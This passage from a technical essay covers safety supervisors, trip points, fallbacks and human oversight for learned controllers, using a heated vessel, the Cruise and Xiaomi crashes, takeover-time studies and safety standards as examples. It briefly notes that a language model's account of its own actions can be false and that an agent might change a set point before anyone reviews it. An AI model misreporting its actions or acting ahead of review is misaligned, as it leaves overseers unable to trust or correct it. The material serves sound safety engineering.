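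The proofs apply only to a mathematical model of the plant, so a wrong value for the car's braking power would invalidate them. They also assume that the controller knows the plant's state. Kresse and colleagues used tasks with few variables and name larger systems as the main remaining challenge. Such methods may work for a vessel with a temperature, a heating element and a valve, but they cannot yet handle a camera-driven car in city traffic.

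### When a learned limit is defensible

Forbidding all change after the first release is unrealistic for many systems. The National Academies describe city streets, hospitals and similar settings as open worlds, where a system will meet new objects or conditions however good its training was. A new kind of vehicle will eventually appear on the road, and a car that never learns about it will keep misjudging it. The National Academies therefore call for an outer loop in which engineers collect data on each novelty, retrain the perception system and adjust the controller to respond to it. Until that work is finished, the car needs a cautious response, such as leaving a wide margin around any unfamiliar object that might move.

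Learning is compatible with fixed limits if it happens between releases. The operating version stays frozen while engineers train its successor, which enters service only after it passes the same checks. For the vessel, a program might be able to verify the new network in minutes. For a car, engineers must repeat a large part of the testing for the network and the supervisor together, which Terrosi and colleagues acknowledge is much more onerous than testing each separately. A company that releases an update every month may not have time for this, and would then have to update less often or make a more modest safety claim.

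A learned limit can also be defensible, but engineers have to freeze it before service and check it by a means that does not depend on the data it was learned from. If the check is a proof over every state in a defined region, the supervisor also has to detect when the plant leaves that region. If the check is statistical, the number of tests limits how strong the claim can be, and the claim no longer applies once the network or the supervisor changes. Learning that continues during operation may tighten the limit but not relax it.

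More data do not make these checks unnecessary. Schoellig and colleagues point out that some methods for learning a plant's behaviour also estimate their own uncertainty, but underestimate it if the assumed form of the model is wrong. Suppose the vessel's engineers fit the further rise, *R*, as a straight-line function of recent heater power. Every new batch narrows the estimated uncertainty around that line. If the mixture itself starts to give off heat above 190 °C, the true rise is a curve, and the supervisor's limit will be wrong in that region even though the estimated uncertainty is small. Only someone who knows the chemistry, or a test designed to reach that region safely, can correct the limit.

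## Interventions that come too late and fallbacks that are unsafe

A supervisor can have its own sensors, fixed limits and full control of the heater and still fail to protect the vessel. It may act after the vessel has left the recoverable set, or it may act in time but use a fallback that does not work or causes new harm.

### The latest moment to act

The earlier calculations assumed an accurate thermometer and a heater that turns off within one cycle. In practice, the thermometer takes time to respond, the supervisor waits for its next reading, the command has to travel, and a relay and a valve have to move. The network still controls the heater during these delays, and its commands may be the worst possible ones.

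Let *D* be the total delay, including the wait for the next check, and *C* the recoverable set. The supervisor may leave the network in charge at time *t* only if

*x*(*t* + *D*) ∈ *C* for every command the network might send in the meantime

Engineers can also write this as a time budget:

*t*<sub>detect</sub> + *t*<sub>compute</sub> + *t*<sub>send</sub> + *t*<sub>act</sub> ≤ *t*<sub>left</sub>

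Here *t*<sub>left</sub> is the shortest time the plant could take to get from the trip point (the reading at which the supervisor intervenes) to the edge of the recoverable set. The time until the mixture reaches 200 °C is longer, but it doesn't account for the stored heat.

Now suppose the operator fits a more powerful heater with a lighter element. At worst, the mixture warms by 2 °C a second and rises another 6 °C after the heater goes off. The thermometer may be wrong by 2 °C. The delays are:

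- 2 seconds for the thermometer to respond
- 1 second until the supervisor's next reading
- 0.5 seconds to compute the command and send it
- 1.5 seconds for the relay and the cooling valve to move

These add up to 5 seconds, during which the mixture can warm by 10 °C. The trip point can therefore be no higher than

200 − (2 × 5) − 6 − 2 = 182 °C

A trip point of 190 °C is too high to keep the mixture below the 200 °C limit. When the thermometer reads 190 °C, the mixture may be at 192 °C. It then reaches 202 °C before the heater goes off and peaks at 208 °C. Even with a perfect thermometer, the peak would be 206 °C. The supervisor would still meet its specification, and its log would record a successful trip.

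By the test given earlier, this is a tuning fault, because a trip point of 182 °C is safe and still lets the vessel reach its working temperature of 180 °C. But each extra second of delay lowers the highest safe trip point by 2 °C, so a total delay of more than 6 seconds would make it a design fault.

More thorough checking of a decision leaves less time to act on it. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), which deals with mobile phone networks, requires each decision to be made, checked and enforced within the time available to the control loop. Fast loops may leave time for only a few checks.

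Engineers also have to measure the delay across the whole control loop. In *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026), AI agents manage part of a mobile network. In 750 measurements, putting a command into effect took between 217 and 339 milliseconds. But the agents made decisions once every 5 seconds, and observing the network took about a second, so the estimate for the complete loop was about 7 seconds. A designer who counted only the time to put a command into effect would have underestimated the delay by a factor of more than 20.

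### Thresholds without numbers

Samizo-AITL's list of forbidden patterns includes stop thresholds without defined numbers. An example would be a rule that the vessel stops heating "if the temperature becomes abnormal". Nobody can test this rule, because it does not specify which batches should trigger a stop. The program must contain a number, so a programmer picks one, perhaps 190 °C, and nobody checks it against the time budget.

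*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and similar machines, lists what designers should specify for each condition a supervisor monitors, including the signal and its update rate, the threshold, the required response, the deadline for that response and who has authority to resolve the event. For the vessel, the specification might be that the thermometer updates every second and that the supervisor cuts the heater and opens the valve at 182 °C, completing both within 5 seconds of the mixture reaching that temperature. A tester can heat the vessel at full power, time the response and record the peak temperature.

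Treating the trip as only a warning removes the deadline again. If an alarm sounds at 182 °C but the heater stays on, *D* includes the time it takes someone to notice and act. If that person always took 10 seconds or less, the alarm would have to sound at 162 °C. Without a maximum response time, the formula gives no trip point, and a successful test shows only that somebody responded quickly that day. An alarm can still be useful in addition to an automatic trip.

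### Computing the recoverable set

Simple arithmetic is enough for the vessel because only a few quantities matter. Engineers have three main methods for more complicated plants.

Reachability analysis works backwards from failure. A program divides the possible states into small cells and marks every cell outside the safe envelope as lost. It then marks as lost every cell from which the fallback could take the plant into a lost cell, and repeats this step until there are no more to mark. The unmarked cells are the recoverable set. The most exact version, Hamilton-Jacobi analysis, finds the largest set that any controller could protect, but *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) points out that the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 divisions per variable, two variables need 10,000 cells and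 six need a trillion.

A Lyapunov function removes the need for the grid. This formula, *V*(*x*), is similar to energy. It is zero at the target state, and from any other nearby state it decreases over time while the fallback is in control. If the whole region where *V*(*x*) ≤ *c* lies inside the safe envelope, a plant that starts in the region stays safe, because *V* would have to rise for it to leave. The region is usually an ellipsoid, so it misses some recoverable states. Nesti and colleagues used this method for their pendulum, then sampled the region's edge in simulation while varying the model's values by 5 per cent. The fallback recovered the pendulum from every state they sampled, but they acknowledge that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

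The third method is the barrier function, which, unlike a Lyapunov function, need not bring the plant back to the target. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, combine the last two methods and add a deadline. Their fallback must return the plant to its normal operating region within *k* control steps, without leaving the safe envelope. For that, *V* has to shrink in each step by at least the fraction

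*α* = 1 − (*r*/*s*)<sup>2/*k*</sup>

where *r* is the smallest distance from the target to the edge of the normal region and *s* the largest distance from the target to the edge of the envelope. If *r* is a tenth of *s*, a deadline of 50 steps requires *V* to shrink by 9 per cent a step, and a deadline of 25 steps requires 17 per cent.

A tight deadline can make the recoverable set smaller. For a simulated aircraft, Adhikary and Dey found usable fallbacks with deadlines of 1 and 2.5 seconds. For a simulated pendulum, they found usable fallbacks with deadlines of 2 and 2.5 seconds, but at 1 second the regions were too small to use. Their method applies only to plants that linear equations can approximate.

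Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, go further in separating the fallback from the risky controller. They choose a trusted recovery path and compute a tube of radius *r* around it. Inside the tube, the fallback reduces the plant's distance from the path at a proportional rate *γ*, while wind or errors in the model push it away at a speed of at most *d*. The plant stays in the tube if

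*d* ≤ *γr*

During operation the supervisor calculates one distance and compares it with *r*. It also predicts when the plant will first leave the tube under the risky controller, and switches no later than that. It must not rely on the plant returning to the tube, because nothing guarantees recovery while the plant is outside.

Berrueta and colleagues tested this on a simulated quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, that had to fly past an obstacle as fast as possible. The obstacle extended between 0.66 and 0.8 metres from its centre, but the fast flight plan assumed only 0.3 metres. They compared three supervisors over 20 flights each:

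| Supervisor | Flights that reached the goal | Average time | Smallest distance from the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function around the assumed 0.3 m obstacle | 0 of 20 | – | – |
| Filter that blends in commands from the recovery controller | 20 of 20 | 6.7 s | 0.23 m |
| Single switch to the recovery controller, inside the tube | 20 of 20 | 5.2 s | 0.15 m |

The first supervisor failed to prevent a collision every time because it enforced the wrong boundary, so its result is not evidence against barrier functions in general. Comparing the other two is fairer, since both allowed for the obstacle's full possible size. In seven flights, the quadrotor reached the edge of the tube before the planned switch, and switching there still worked.

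They then ran the method on a full-size autonomous racing car in the rain, at up to 45 miles per hour. Handing over to the recovery controller took about half a second, so the supervisor predicted 5 seconds ahead and adjusted its hand-over threshold. In one corner it switched 0.93 seconds before the predicted violation. The supervisor intervened eight times in a 30-minute run, and the car recovered each time. This is encouraging, but eight successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 31 per cent, and the car's computer used approximations of the quantities in the proof. There was also no run without the supervisor, so we don't know how many of the eight interventions were needed.

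### Fallbacks that fail when the plant needs them

A correct trip point does not help if the fallback cannot work from the state in which it starts. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) requires engineers to check in advance that every state in which a switch can happen lies inside the region where they have verified the fallback. The paper assumes that the switch takes no time. If it takes time, the check has to cover every state that the plant can reach before the fallback takes effect. In the vessel, the trip comes at a reading of 182 °C, but by the time the valve opens, the mixture may be at 194 °C and the heating element very hot.

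Technicians rarely test a fallback under such conditions. They might open the vessel's cooling valve once a week at the end of a batch, when the mixture is at 150 °C and the heater is near idle. The temperature falls and the valve passes, but this test does not show that the temperature would rise only 6 °C further after a trip at full power, or that enough coolant flows when the vessel is at its hottest. A better test would fill the vessel with a harmless liquid of similar heat capacity, run the heater at full power until the supervisor trips, and measure the peak temperature. Nesti and colleagues likewise set their rover's speed limits by experiment, because its wheels slipped on the corridor floor and braking was hard to predict.

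The fallback may also need the part whose failure triggered it. If the vessel's fallback were its old controller, which uses the thermometer to set the heater, it would not help after a thermometer fault. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that one failure in sensing, modelling or timing can invalidate both the supervisor's permission and the fallback. In its example, a robot carrying a mug can put it down only if there is a suitable surface and a way to reach it. A robot whose camera has just failed may be unable to find either. Cutting the heater and opening the valve is a better last resort than the old controller because neither action depends on a reading.

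Even a fallback that works as designed can be dangerous. Suppose cooling the mixture too quickly thickens it enough to stall the stirrer. Heat from the reaction could then build up in the middle of the vessel while the thermometer near the wall showed a falling temperature. Opening the valve in stages might prevent this, but with slower cooling the temperature rises further after the trip, so the trip point must be set lower.

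Stopping everything is unsafe for many systems. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) proposes fallbacks that keep city services running at a basic level. When automatic control of the electricity supply goes wrong, the fallback rotates power cuts between areas but exempts clinics and lifts. Traffic signals revert to fixed timings, with a pedestrian crossing phase in every cycle. The proposal also requires drills and simulations of each fallback before the system goes into service.

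### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. According to the chronology that Cruise gave to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), its car first stopped, then tried to pull over out of traffic, pulling her forward.

One of the Cruise robotaxi's tyres had pinned the pedestrian, according to the Los Angeles Times' *General Motors recalls all Cruise robotaxis after one dragged a pedestrian* (2023). NHTSA found that the car dragged her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles put its speed at 7 miles per hour and said the manoeuvre had likely increased her injuries (Anchorage Daily News, 2023).

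After a collision, the Cruise car's fallback was to pull over, which NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* describes as meant to minimise safety risks and other disruption. This makes sense after a minor bump on a busy road, where a stationary car might cause another crash. NHTSA quotes Cruise as saying the defect was that the Collision Detection Subsystem could make the car pull over when it should have stayed put, for instance after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground in its path.

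The fallback was therefore safe only if the car correctly judged what it had hit. A designer can compare the worst outcomes of a wrong judgement. A car that wrongly stays still blocks a lane and another vehicle may hit it, whereas one that wrongly moves may drag someone. Staying still is clearly the better default on a city street, and the car could move once a separate check had confirmed that nobody was underneath or touching it. A stationary car is in much more danger on a motorway, so the same default might not suit both roads.

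Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. Fortune (2023) reports that cars with the update remain stationary in similar cases. Cruise had estimated that without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 cars drove 100 miles a day, that would mean one such crash every three and a half months to three years.

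NHTSA later announced a consent order with Cruise over incomplete crash reports, two of which left out what happened after the impact. Without those details, the accident would have looked like a collision caused by another driver, and readers could not have found the fault in the fallback.

### Handing control back

Once the fallback has cooled the vessel, the supervisor can return the heater to the network automatically. If the network is still faulty, it will drive the temperature up again. Suppose each round of heating, tripping and cooling takes 5 minutes, so the relay and valve have to work 12 times an hour. If they fail once in 10,000 demands, the operator can expect a failure after about 35 days of this, although each trip taken alone looked like a success. (Repeated activation also made MCAS more dangerous on the Boeing 737 MAX.)

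Very rapid switching brings the further risk of instability, even if each controller is stable by itself. Let *V* measure how far the plant is from its target. Suppose each hand-over can multiply *V* by up to *μ*, after which *V* decays at a rate *λ*. If each controller stays in charge for a time *τ*, *V* shrinks overall when

*μe*<sup>−*λτ*</sup> < 1, or *τ* > ln *μ* / *λ*

With *μ* = 4 and *λ* = 0.2 per second, *τ* has to be at least 7 seconds.

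This minimum time is called the dwell time. Adhikary and Dey keep each fallback controller active for at least two control steps. *Taming the Agentic RAN* sets a dwell time of 8 seconds, just above its estimated loop delay of 7 seconds, and its test software won't start if the dwell time is shorter than the delay. Otherwise the software could reverse a change before its effect appeared. In the vessel, the dwell time should similarly exceed 5 seconds. It must apply only to the return of control to the network, because a rule that the network keeps control of the heater for at least 5 seconds would block the supervisor when intervention is most urgent.

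The strongest remedy is a latch, which holds the fallback in place until a person resets it. Nesti and colleagues latch their rover's emergency stop, so the network stays disconnected until an operator acknowledges the stop. The rover's speed limits don't require a reset.

A staged return falls between a latch and an immediate hand-over. For the vessel, it could work like this:

1. The fallback stays in control until the mixture has been below 170 °C for a minute.
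2. The network computes commands without being connected to the heater, and the supervisor checks whether any of them would have caused a trip.
3. The network gets the heater back with a limit of 30 per cent power.
4. After 10 minutes without a trip, the supervisor lifts the limit.
5. A second trip within the hour latches the fallback until an engineer has found the cause.

Berrueta and colleagues note that returning to the risky controller needs a separate proof, which they leave to future work. Their guarantee therefore does not cover the racing car's returns to its aggressive line between recoveries. A latch would avoid this gap. Latching a batch vessel means losing the batch, but a latch is less suitable for a car, which may block a road until someone arrives.

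### The cost of acting early

The vessel's trip point of 182 °C is only 2 °C above its working temperature, so if the thermometer reads 2 °C high, the supervisor stops a good batch. The supervisor could wait for a second high reading before tripping, but this would add a second to the delay and lower the trip point to 180 °C, so the vessel could not hold its working temperature. Uber made a similar trade-off with the one-second pause in its test cars.

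A supervisor that looks further ahead can act earlier, but may stop the plant for dangers that never occur. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) varied how many steps ahead its supervisor predicted. With one or two steps, the supervisor reacted too late, so it triggered the fallback often and still failed to keep the journey achievable. On journeys without faults, the false rejection rate rose from 1 per cent at one step to 11 per cent at six. At eight steps the rate dropped to 2 per cent and every journey succeeded, which does not fit a simple trade-off. All the success rates are multiples of one sixth, so there may have been only six journeys per setting, too few to identify the best number of steps.

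False trips cost money. If one batch in 20 trips for no reason and each lost batch costs €2,000, a plant that makes 1,000 batches a year loses €100,000. False trips also lead operators to distrust the supervisor. If a real danger arises in one batch in 1,000, operators will see 50 false trips for every real one, and they will be right 98 per cent of the time if they assume a trip is false. Once they routinely bypass the supervisor, as operators at Bayer did for a different reason, the dangerous batch has no protection.

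Managers may then want to raise the trip point. At 186 °C, false trips would become much rarer, but the worst-case peak would be 204 °C. The safer way to gain room is to reduce one of the quantities that the supervisor has to allow for:

| Change to the vessel | Highest safe trip point |
|---|---|
| None | 182 °C |
| A thermometer accurate to 0.5 °C | 183.5 °C |
| A thermometer that responds 1 second sooner | 184 °C |
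| A trusted limit on heater power above 170 °C, so the mixture warms by at most 0.5 °C a second | 189.5 °C |

The last change helps most. The limiter must be as trustworthy as the supervisor, because the trip point now depends on it. With the same 5-second delay and 2 °C of sensor error, the limiter would take effect by the time the mixture reached 182 °C, well before the new trip point. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* treats frequent activation of a safety filter as a possible sign of shrinking margins, so the operator should still record and investigate each trip. In normal operation, the limiter would make the last 10 °C of heating take 20 seconds instead of 5.

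## A human as the only safeguard

In some plants, a person rather than a technical supervisor watches the controller and steps in when something looks wrong. For the vessel, this would be an operator with a temperature display, an alarm and a red button that cuts the heater and opens the cooling valve. The fallback is the same as before, but a person now decides when to trigger it.

This is a structural choice, even if nobody discussed it as one. A designer who leaves out the supervisor hands its whole specification to the operator, including how fast to respond, how rarely to fail and which readings to trust. No reviewer would accept a program as supervisor if its response time and failure rate were unknown, but people often get the job on those terms. To do it, an operator needs four things:

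- **Time** to notice the danger, understand it and act before the plant leaves the recoverable set.
- **Information** that shows the danger and does not come only from the controller.
- **Authority** to stop the plant, with a control that works at once and managers who accept a lost batch.
- **A workload that allows attention**, with enough to do to stay alert and not so much that the warning gets lost.

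The time available to the operator is the easiest to calculate. The vessel's more powerful heater warms the mixture by 2 °C a second. With the same delays and sensor error as before, even an alarm set at the working temperature of 180 °C, which would ring in every batch, would leave the operator 1 second to press the button. With the original heater, at 0.5 °C a second, the operator would have 15 seconds, so the same person could be a reasonable safeguard with that heater and useless with the more powerful one.

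### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people do badly at the work that automation leaves them. She argued that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator. The operator's job is then usually to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Bainbridge cites vigilance studies from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. The paper gives no sample sizes or spread for this figure, so the figure is better evidence that attention fades than of when a particular operator will miss something. Bainbridge concludes that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring, but someone still has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve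 this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

A good controller can also hide a failure. Suppose a side reaction in the vessel starts to give off heat. The network lowers the heater power to compensate, and the display stays at 180 °C. The temperature starts to climb only when the power has reached zero. Until then, even an operator who watched the temperature closely would see nothing wrong.

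Taking over is harder still. Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing around the target. This skill fades without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a sense of this. An operator who has to act within seconds has no time to do so, and usually the plant is behaving strangely and needs more skill than normal to control.

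A person also struggles to supervise a controller that is better at the job. The vessel's operator cannot tell whether 64 per cent power is the right setting, because the company bought the network to make that judgement. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task, and thinks the operator can at most judge whether the computer's decisions are acceptable. Sha's supervisor avoids the problem by testing whether the plant is still recoverable. A display could help the operator make the same check by showing the temperature plus the further rise from stored heat, next to the limit of 200.

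Bainbridge accepts manual shutdown as a safeguard if the process can wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, however, it should be automatic. Failures that develop within a few seconds, without warning, need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

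### How long a takeover takes

Researchers have measured handovers far more often in driving than in control rooms. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. They defined takeover time as the time from a warning or critical event to the driver's first braking, steering or button press.

The studies produced 520 average times, one for each experimental condition, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds between conditions. Individual drivers also varied within conditions. In one experiment, drivers given a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds between them. Conditions with longer average times also tended to have a wider spread between drivers (a correlation of 0.82).

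Several circumstances changed the average:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Large time budget instead of a small one | +1.35 s |
| Handheld device in use | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with an alert driver | +1.19 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual warning alone | −1.41 s |

The first row is less worrying than it looks because drivers with more time use some of it to check their mirrors and assess the situation. The rows on closed eyes and on types of warning are each based on five or fewer studies.

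A designer needs to know how many people will be too late, and an average does not give that. Suppose takeover times have a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5, and follow a log-normal distribution, a common shape for data with a long tail of slow responses. The share of late takeovers would then be:

| Time available | Takeovers that come too late |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 41% |
| 5 seconds | 9% |
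| 7 seconds | 2% |
| 10 seconds | 0.3% |

These drivers would need 8.6 seconds, nearly three times their average, to match the IEC's pressure valve, which may fail about once in 150 demands. Even this figure is optimistic, because the reported averages exclude participants who never reacted, and more time would not help them. If one driver in 100 is asleep, the failure rate cannot fall below 1 per cent.

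Nearly all the studies used simulators, where nobody is in danger, and only five used a real car. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results cannot establish a safe time budget, because collisions depend on the extreme cases. They also measured how quickly drivers responded but not how well, and some of the studies found that when time was short, drivers responded fast but dangerously, for example by braking or steering violently.

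### The Xiaomi crash near Tongling

On 29 March 2025, three college students died when a Xiaomi SU7 car hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, China. The car had been driving at 116 km/h with Navigate on Autopilot, a feature that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. According to AFP (2025), Xiaomi said the car detected an obstacle in a section with roadworks, warned the driver and handed over control.

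News reports differ slightly on how long the driver had. Carscoops gives the sequence from Xiaomi's data:

- At 10:44:24 pm the system warned of an obstacle and began to brake.
- One second later the driver took control, steered left and applied 31 per cent brake pressure.
- After another second the driver steered slightly right and increased the braking to 38 per cent.

The car hit the barrier at about 97 km/h. TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025) reports that no more than three seconds passed between the warning and the impact. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* reports that the driver took over within a second of the warning and the car crashed three seconds later, for a total of about four seconds.

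If the speed fell steadily from 116 to 97 km/h, the car covered roughly 89 metres in three seconds or 118 metres in four. Braking hard from 116 km/h, at 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 65 metres to stop. To stop in time, the driver would have had to brake at full force within about 0.7 seconds of the warning in the three-second case, or 1.7 seconds in the four-second case. Drivers in the driving studies took an average of 2.72 seconds to respond at all. This driver responded in about one second, which is fast, but had almost no time to work out what the obstacle was and braked well below full force.

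The SU7's driver was the only safeguard against a barrier across the lane. TechNode reports that the car's automatic emergency braking could respond to vehicles but did not stop for objects such as cones, barriers and guardrails, because reacting to them might cause false braking.

The car had also detected signs that this safeguard was weak. Fortune (2025) reports that the car issued alerts because the driver was apparently not holding the wheel. Xiaomi's data recorded slight distraction in the eight minutes before the crash, yet the car was still travelling at 116 km/h when it reached the roadworks. Drivers in China must stay attentive when using such systems, and TechNode notes that this driver could be held liable, but liability does not give a driver more time to brake. Chinese government guidelines from September 2024 had suggested at least 10 seconds between a warning and the driver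 taking back control.

China has since adopted a mandatory standard for driver assistance, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Work on it began in January 2024, according to the drafting notes, *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》（征求意见稿）编制说明* (National Automotive Standardization Technical Committee, 2025), so it is not simply a response to the crash. The notes cite accidents caused by the systems' limits and by drivers' misuse. Since the start of 2026, 70 per cent of new passenger cars sold in China have had combined driver assistance, according to *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released* (Li, 2026).

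The September 2025 consultation draft, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求* (2025), addresses the driver's attention and the car's own abilities separately. For the more capable navigation systems, it sets a timetable for a driver who looks away:

1. Within 5 seconds, the car asks the driver to look at the road.
2. Within 3 more seconds, it intensifies the request.
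3. Within another 5 seconds, it tells the driver to take control immediately.
4. Within another 10 seconds, it begins to bring itself to a stop.

A car that used all the permitted time would travel for 23 seconds, or about 770 metres at 120 km/h, before this last step. The timetable protects against a driver falling asleep on an open road, but it would not prevent a collision with a barrier 100 metres ahead.

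Another clause of the draft covers the barrier. It requires a car with a navigation system to drive towards a closed lane at a simulated roadworks site and avoid a collision. The car must repeat the test at night if the system works at night. Automatic emergency braking may help, according to the drafters' notes. This corrects the design by moving the task of avoiding the barrier from the driver to the car. One successful run in each condition is weak evidence of reliability, though the draft also requires road tests and a review of the manufacturer's safety documents. Designers must also allow for the driver's reaction time when the system fails or reaches its limits.

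### Alarms, approvals and dashboards

An operator in a control room may have more time than a driver but has many more things to look at. Suppose a cooling pump stops and sets off 60 alarms in two minutes, such as low flow, high temperature and high pressure. Reading them at five seconds each takes five minutes. This is called an alarm flood, and every alarm in it may be correct. Bainbridge warns that a mass of flashing red lights confuses people. She recommends software that analyses the alarms and directs the operator to the right part of the plant, though the operator then depends on that software as well.

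AI agents give operators more to check. Besanson describes a "dashboard anti-pattern", in which the operator sees alerts on a screen only after the agent has acted. If the vessel's language model raises the set point to 210 °C and the change appears in a list, the operator is reading about a change that has already been made. When there are many such alerts, people tend either to acknowledge them all or to stop responding. A dashboard is still useful for investigations and for spotting slow trends, but it cannot block a command.

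The obvious improvement is to hold each action until a person approves it. This works only if the person can keep up. Besanson treats the operators as a queue, and the simplest case has one operator. Let *λ* be the number of requests per hour and *μ* the number the operator can review. If requests arrive at random and review times vary in the usual way for such models, the average wait is

*W* = *λ* / (*μ*(*μ* − *λ*))

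Suppose a careful review takes 3 minutes on average, so that *μ* is 20:

| Requests per hour | Average wait | Requests that wait more than 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 minutes | 9% |
| 16 | 12 minutes | 41% |
| 18 | 27 minutes | 64% |

The queue grows without limit at 20 or more requests an hour. Besanson's rule is that the system must automatically refuse an action if nobody can review it while it is still reversible. Approving it by default would remove the safeguard when operators are busiest.

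The formula assumes that operators keep reviewing carefully however long the queue gets. In practice, they can clear it by spending 30 seconds on each request. At 18 requests an hour, this cuts the average wait from 27 minutes to about 5 seconds, which looks excellent even though nobody is really checking. To know whether approval works, a manager has to measure how many bad requests the operators reject. Planting false requests would measure this, but Bainbridge warns against artificially raising the rate of computer failures, because operators then stop trusting the system.

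Advice from a computer does not always reduce an operator's workload. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study in which operators performed worse with computer assistance because they still made the decisions themselves and had the extra task of checking the computer. There is less evidence on people approving the actions of modern AI agents. Besanson's simulation had no human participants, and its two simulated reviewers were busy only about 42 per cent of the time, so it did not test overload.

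### When a person is a sound safeguard

People do rescue failing automation. The day before Lion Air flight 610 crashed, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. Indonesian investigators reported that this crew switched off the electric trim, flew on by hand and landed safely. They had several minutes, a working switch and a third pilot in the cockpit. Accident reports also give a biased picture of human performance, because successful rescues often go uninvestigated. Written procedures cannot cover every situation, and a person may recognise a danger that the supervisor was not designed to detect.

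Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act also requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems and can disregard, override or reverse their output. Such oversight is sound where the system holds an action until a person approves it and refusing the action leaves the plant safe. In Besanson's example, a manager has 10 minutes to approve a purchase order above €50,000 before the system rejects it. A change to the vessel's recipe for tomorrow's batches can also wait for approval. An emergency cut in heater power can't safely wait, so the automatic supervisor has to make it without approval.

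The operator also needs an independent view of the plant, because Joo and Kim found that a language model's account of its own actions can be false. The operator should always be able to stop the vessel, but should not be able to keep the heater on after the supervisor has cut it. Then if the operator stops the vessel needlessly or tries to keep heating it when it should stop, the mistake will affect production before it affects safety.

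If a handover is too short, the easiest remedies to propose are training and louder warnings, and both help. In the driving studies, having practised once saved about a second, and a sound or vibration saved somewhat more than a purely visual warning. A review of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, associates takeover alerts with a reduction of 64.7 per cent. But a driver who improves from 5 seconds to 3 is still too late for a barrier that requires full braking within 1.7 seconds. Training is also hardest to provide for the failures that matter most, because a simulator cannot reproduce a fault nobody has anticipated.

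Alarm volume and training hours are settings under the earlier test for design faults. In the vessel with the powerful heater, no setting lets a person reliably press the button within one second of the alarm, so the fault is in the design. The engineer can slow the heater, detect the danger earlier or install an automatic trip. The trip frees the operator for work that suits a person better, such as finding out why the supervisor had to act.

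## What standards and regulators prohibit, and how firmly

Good engineering reasons against an arrangement do not by themselves stop a company from building it. That depends on the rules that apply to the plant, and these differ in strength:

| Strength | What a designer who disagrees can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legal prohibition | Nothing, short of getting the law changed | From January 2027, machinery sold in the EU may not change its own safety settings in ways that could create a hazard |
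| Binding requirement | Choose how to meet it, but not whether | US nuclear plants must keep their protection working when a control system fails |
| Not recommended unless justified | Use the technique, record the reasons and persuade the assessor | AI that corrects faults in safety software at SIL 2 or above |
| Advice | Ignore it, and perhaps have to explain why after an accident | Language models should not make safety decisions in industrial plants |

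Most of the detailed rules are in technical standards. A clause containing the word "shall" binds only companies that claim to follow the standard, but the law often gives companies little choice about following it. US nuclear regulations incorporate one such standard by reference. US workplace rules require operators of hazardous chemical processes to document that their equipment follows recognised good engineering practice, which in effect means the main standards. In the EU, a manufacturer that follows an officially listed standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

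Documents that contain no requirements can also matter in court. Ladkin (2024) points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that courts take IEC documents as guidance on how the profession thinks things should be done, and pay little attention to whether a clause is a requirement or only information.

### The IEC 61508 entry on artificial intelligence

Part 3 of the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 includes "artificial intelligence – fault correction" in a table of software architecture techniques. The table makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1, and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. People often cite this one entry as banning AI above SIL 1, but a designer can still use the technique, and should give the reasons during safety planning and agree them with the assessor.

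The entry covers only AI inside safety-related software that responds to faults, which is a narrower scope than it is commonly thought to have. Part 7's description of the technique refers to rules derived from the specification, which fits the expert systems of the 1980s better than a neural network. The entry does not apply to the vessel's network as long as the network only runs the heater and a separate supervisor performs the safety function.

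The rest of IEC 61508 would be a bigger obstacle to a learned supervisor at SIL 2. Ladkin notes that the standard's techniques do not work for software whose internal structure nobody can analyse, and specialists still disagree about using statistical evidence instead. The table that grades AI fault correction gives the same grades to "dynamic reconfiguration", in which software rearranges itself during operation.

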